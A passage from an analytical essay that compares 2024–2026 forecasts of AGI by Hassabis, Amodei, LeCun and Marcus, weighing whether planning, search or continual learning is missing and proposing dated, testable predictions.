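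A defender of the narrow claim could say that 0.3 is too low, because R1 isn't an AGI. With 0.6 instead, the probability of the narrow claim falls only to 24%. Repeating the update for every later model that follows R1's recipe would also be a mistake, since those models aren't independent evidence.

### Does the list change whenever an ability arrives?

Four lists of missing capabilities that Hassabis gave between early 2024 and April 2026 each have roughly five items. Over that time, reasoning and planning became *long-term* reasoning and planning, and he added new items as he dropped others. If he can respond to every success by adding something to the list, no success will ever count against the forecast.

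Defenders of the forecast can reply that a correct diagnosis also changes as people fix the problems it identified. A mechanic who finds a flat battery and worn brakes will cross the battery off her list after replacing it, but that doesn't mean she was wrong about it. This fairly describes what happened with reasoning. Legg and Hassabis said models lacked deliberation, researchers trained them to deliberate, and the models became much better.

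It's a poor description of what happened with tree search. The forecast correctly identified a weakness in language models but was wrong about how to fix it, since a smaller change was enough.

New items on the list also have a more innocent explanation, which is that some flaws are hard to notice until others are fixed. Few people would have complained in 2023 that a chatbot didn't get better at its job over six months, because it couldn't do the job.

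A list can also change because an item turns out to measure less than people thought. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In 2026 Patel told him the prediction had been right, but Patel was still dissatisfied because he had assumed such a system could automate large parts of office work. He had chosen a poor indicator of the ability he cared about, and wasn't changing his standard to protect a theory. The camp may also have chosen poor indicators for some of its early items.

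Written predictions could distinguish between these explanations if each specified the ability, the test, the passing score, the kind of system and the date. The ability would need a fixed measure, such as "a project of 2,000 hours", because "long-term planning" can always be redefined to mean a longer term.

For example, Patel asked Amodei how long it would be before Patel had no preference between a human video editor and an AI one, each with six months' experience working for him. Amodei guessed one to three years, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He thought broad training and learning within the context window might be enough, though he also saw a good chance of solving continual learning in the next year or two. Hassabis could predict instead that no system with frozen weights will meet Patel's standard by February 2029. If one did, Hassabis would have to drop continual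 learning as a requirement for this kind of work. If only systems that changed their own weights succeeded, that would strongly support his diagnosis.

A forecast with a number and a date can still be hard to check. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forum poster who had noted Hassabis's remarks about missing abilities said that this hadn't come true even at Anthropic. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many people using its models. He also called it "a very weak criterion", because a model can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks. The dispute might have been avoided if the prediction had specified whose code counted and how to measure it.

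Hassabis's Einstein test is more demanding than anything on his lists. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) presents it as a way to distinguish creating new knowledge from repeating known answers. The test would help decide whether a system is an AGI, but it wouldn't show whether the system needed a new idea to get there. Hassabis also hasn't said when he expects a model to pass.

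DeepMind has an interest in the forecast that language models need search and planning, because its reputation rests on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and the forecast makes that work look like the missing half of AGI. The forecast also suits a company that has struggled to keep up with its rivals' language models. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the restructuring in August followed model delays and a string of departures. But Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind pursues both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force". According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unofficial summary of an interview, the laboratory once ran language models, AlphaZero-style systems and designs inspired by neuroscience in parallel, and moved resources to scaling when it began to show results. People who really thought the odds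 were about even would be expected to act this way, although a rich company might hedge in the same way whatever its leaders believed. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells scaled-up models, so the companies' motives are little help in judging which view is right.

### Can breakthroughs still be missing two or three years before AGI?

In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint. Six months earlier he had given even odds that at least one big idea was missing. The two statements are consistent only if he thinks researchers could find and use any missing idea very quickly.

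Let $q$ be the probability that AGI needs a new big idea. Let $a$ be the chance of AGI within three years if it doesn't, and $b$ the chance if it does. The overall chance is

$$P=(1-q)\,a+q\,b$$

Hassabis hasn't published these numbers, so the values here are assumptions. With $q=0.5$ and $a=0.8$, an overall chance of 50% requires only $b=0.2$, so he could think the missing idea will probably take longer than three years and still put the 50% point at three years. If $q$ is 0.7, to reflect the way he leaned in January, $b$ has to be about 0.37. If "expects" means a 75% chance, $b$ has to be 0.6 even with $q=0.5$ and $a=0.9$. He would then have to think researchers will probably find an unknown idea, test it, scale it up and build it into an AGI by late 2029.

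Past progress has been both fast and slow. OpenAI released o1 only months after Hassabis told Patel that large models lacked planning and search. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but ChatGPT didn't appear until five years later. An idea that nobody has had yet would need to match the faster pace, while one that already works in a laboratory's small experiments would have a head start.

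The forum poster thought the dates and the list were inconsistent, and suggested forecasting each missing ability separately instead of AGI as a whole. The poster guessed that most people's timelines would then get longer. For example, if four abilities each have an independent 80% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Hassabis probably wouldn't accept that the chances are independent. He named four abilities in April but at most one or two missing ideas, which implies that one idea could fix several problems. A good method of continual learning, for example, might also improve memory.

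The same poster pointed out that these research problems are decades old. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, go back to the early 1990s. A crude rule of thumb makes the objection more precise. If a problem has survived $t$ units of work, the chance that the next $s$ units will solve it is roughly

$$\frac{s}{t+s}$$

If the rule counts years, 35 years of failure give an 8% chance of success in the three years left. But the rule should count research rather than years, and researchers now have far more money, better tools and some help from AI.

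How much that help matters is uncertain. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. METR later estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was about a factor of two. At double the pace, the next three years would contain six years' worth of work, which raises the chance only to 15%. To reach 50%, they would have to contain as much work on these problems as the previous 35 years. Growth in funding might achieve that, but the poster thought nearly all the new money was going into scaling language models and image and video generators, with very little left for the missing science.

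A better reply is that many of the early failures on planning and memory may have had more to do with the networks of the time than with the ideas. Reinforcement learning was also decades old when it produced reasoning models, and Noam Brown thought it would have achieved almost nothing with a network as weak as GPT-2. Old problems are also sometimes solved quickly. The host of the Y Combinator interview described protein structure prediction, which DeepMind solved, as a 50-year grand challenge. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the old problems that someone solved.

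### Where the rival forecasts disagree

Supporters of the other two views have been more willing than the camp to say what will happen and when.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Early 2025 | New architectures far surpass current systems in three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI replaces the work of software engineers within a year | January 2027 |
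| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center": about even odds in one to three years, 90% in ten | 2027–2029; 2036 |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | No AGI this decade | End of the decade |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028–2029 |

LeCun made his forecast at Davos, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's January prediction. Amodei uses "country of geniuses" to mean many copies of a system at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. Marcus uses Hassabis's definition of AGI, so their forecasts directly contradict each other.

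Amodei's and Hassabis's dates overlap so much that the arrival of AGI in 2028 would fit both forecasts. Deciding between their views would require looking at how the system worked. The dead-end view is easier to distinguish from the others. LeCun said that nobody "in their right mind" would still use today's generative systems as the central component of an AI system, whereas Hassabis and Amodei both expect them to remain central. It should be possible to tell who was right from the best systems of early 2030.

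Even this could turn into an argument about what counts as a language model. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun wants networks that learn from images, video and other noisy data, which he says language model developers tend to ignore. But Google has trained Gemini on images and audio from the start, and Hassabis told Y Combinator that DeepMind builds its Genie world model on top of Gemini. He also expects robots to run on models of this kind. If a descendant of Gemini is planning a robot's movements in 2030, it will be hard to call language models a dead end, but LeCun will have a strong case if the best robots use a network trained from scratch on video.

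The scaling and planning-and-search views differ most clearly on learning on the job. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human reading, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem, not a research problem. Hassabis doubts that a longer window would be enough. A direct test would be to give an agent with frozen weights a much longer context and put it in a real job. If it improved as much between its first month and its sixth as a new employee does, the scaling view would gain support. The planning-and-search view would gain support if the agent stopped improving after a week while a similar agent that updated its weights kept improving.

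They may also differ over work that is hard to check. Amodei is nearly certain that training on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, and says this is already happening to a substantial degree. His remaining doubt is about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Planning a Mars mission is very close to what Hassabis means by long-term planning. If models kept improving at code and mathematics for several years but made little progress at plans with distant consequences, that would favour the planning-and-search view over the scaling view. Steady progress at both, without a new component, would favour the scaling view.

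Amodei's prediction about software engineers is the first to come due, in January 2027. Its meaning is already open to dispute, because he told Patel that AI doing all of today's engineering tasks is different from companies needing 90% fewer engineers. He had earlier guessed that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027, give or take a year or two.

If no AGI has appeared by 2030, both Amodei and Hassabis will have been wrong about the date. But the delay would also support Hassabis's claim that language models are not sufficient, because it would make it more likely that something was missing.
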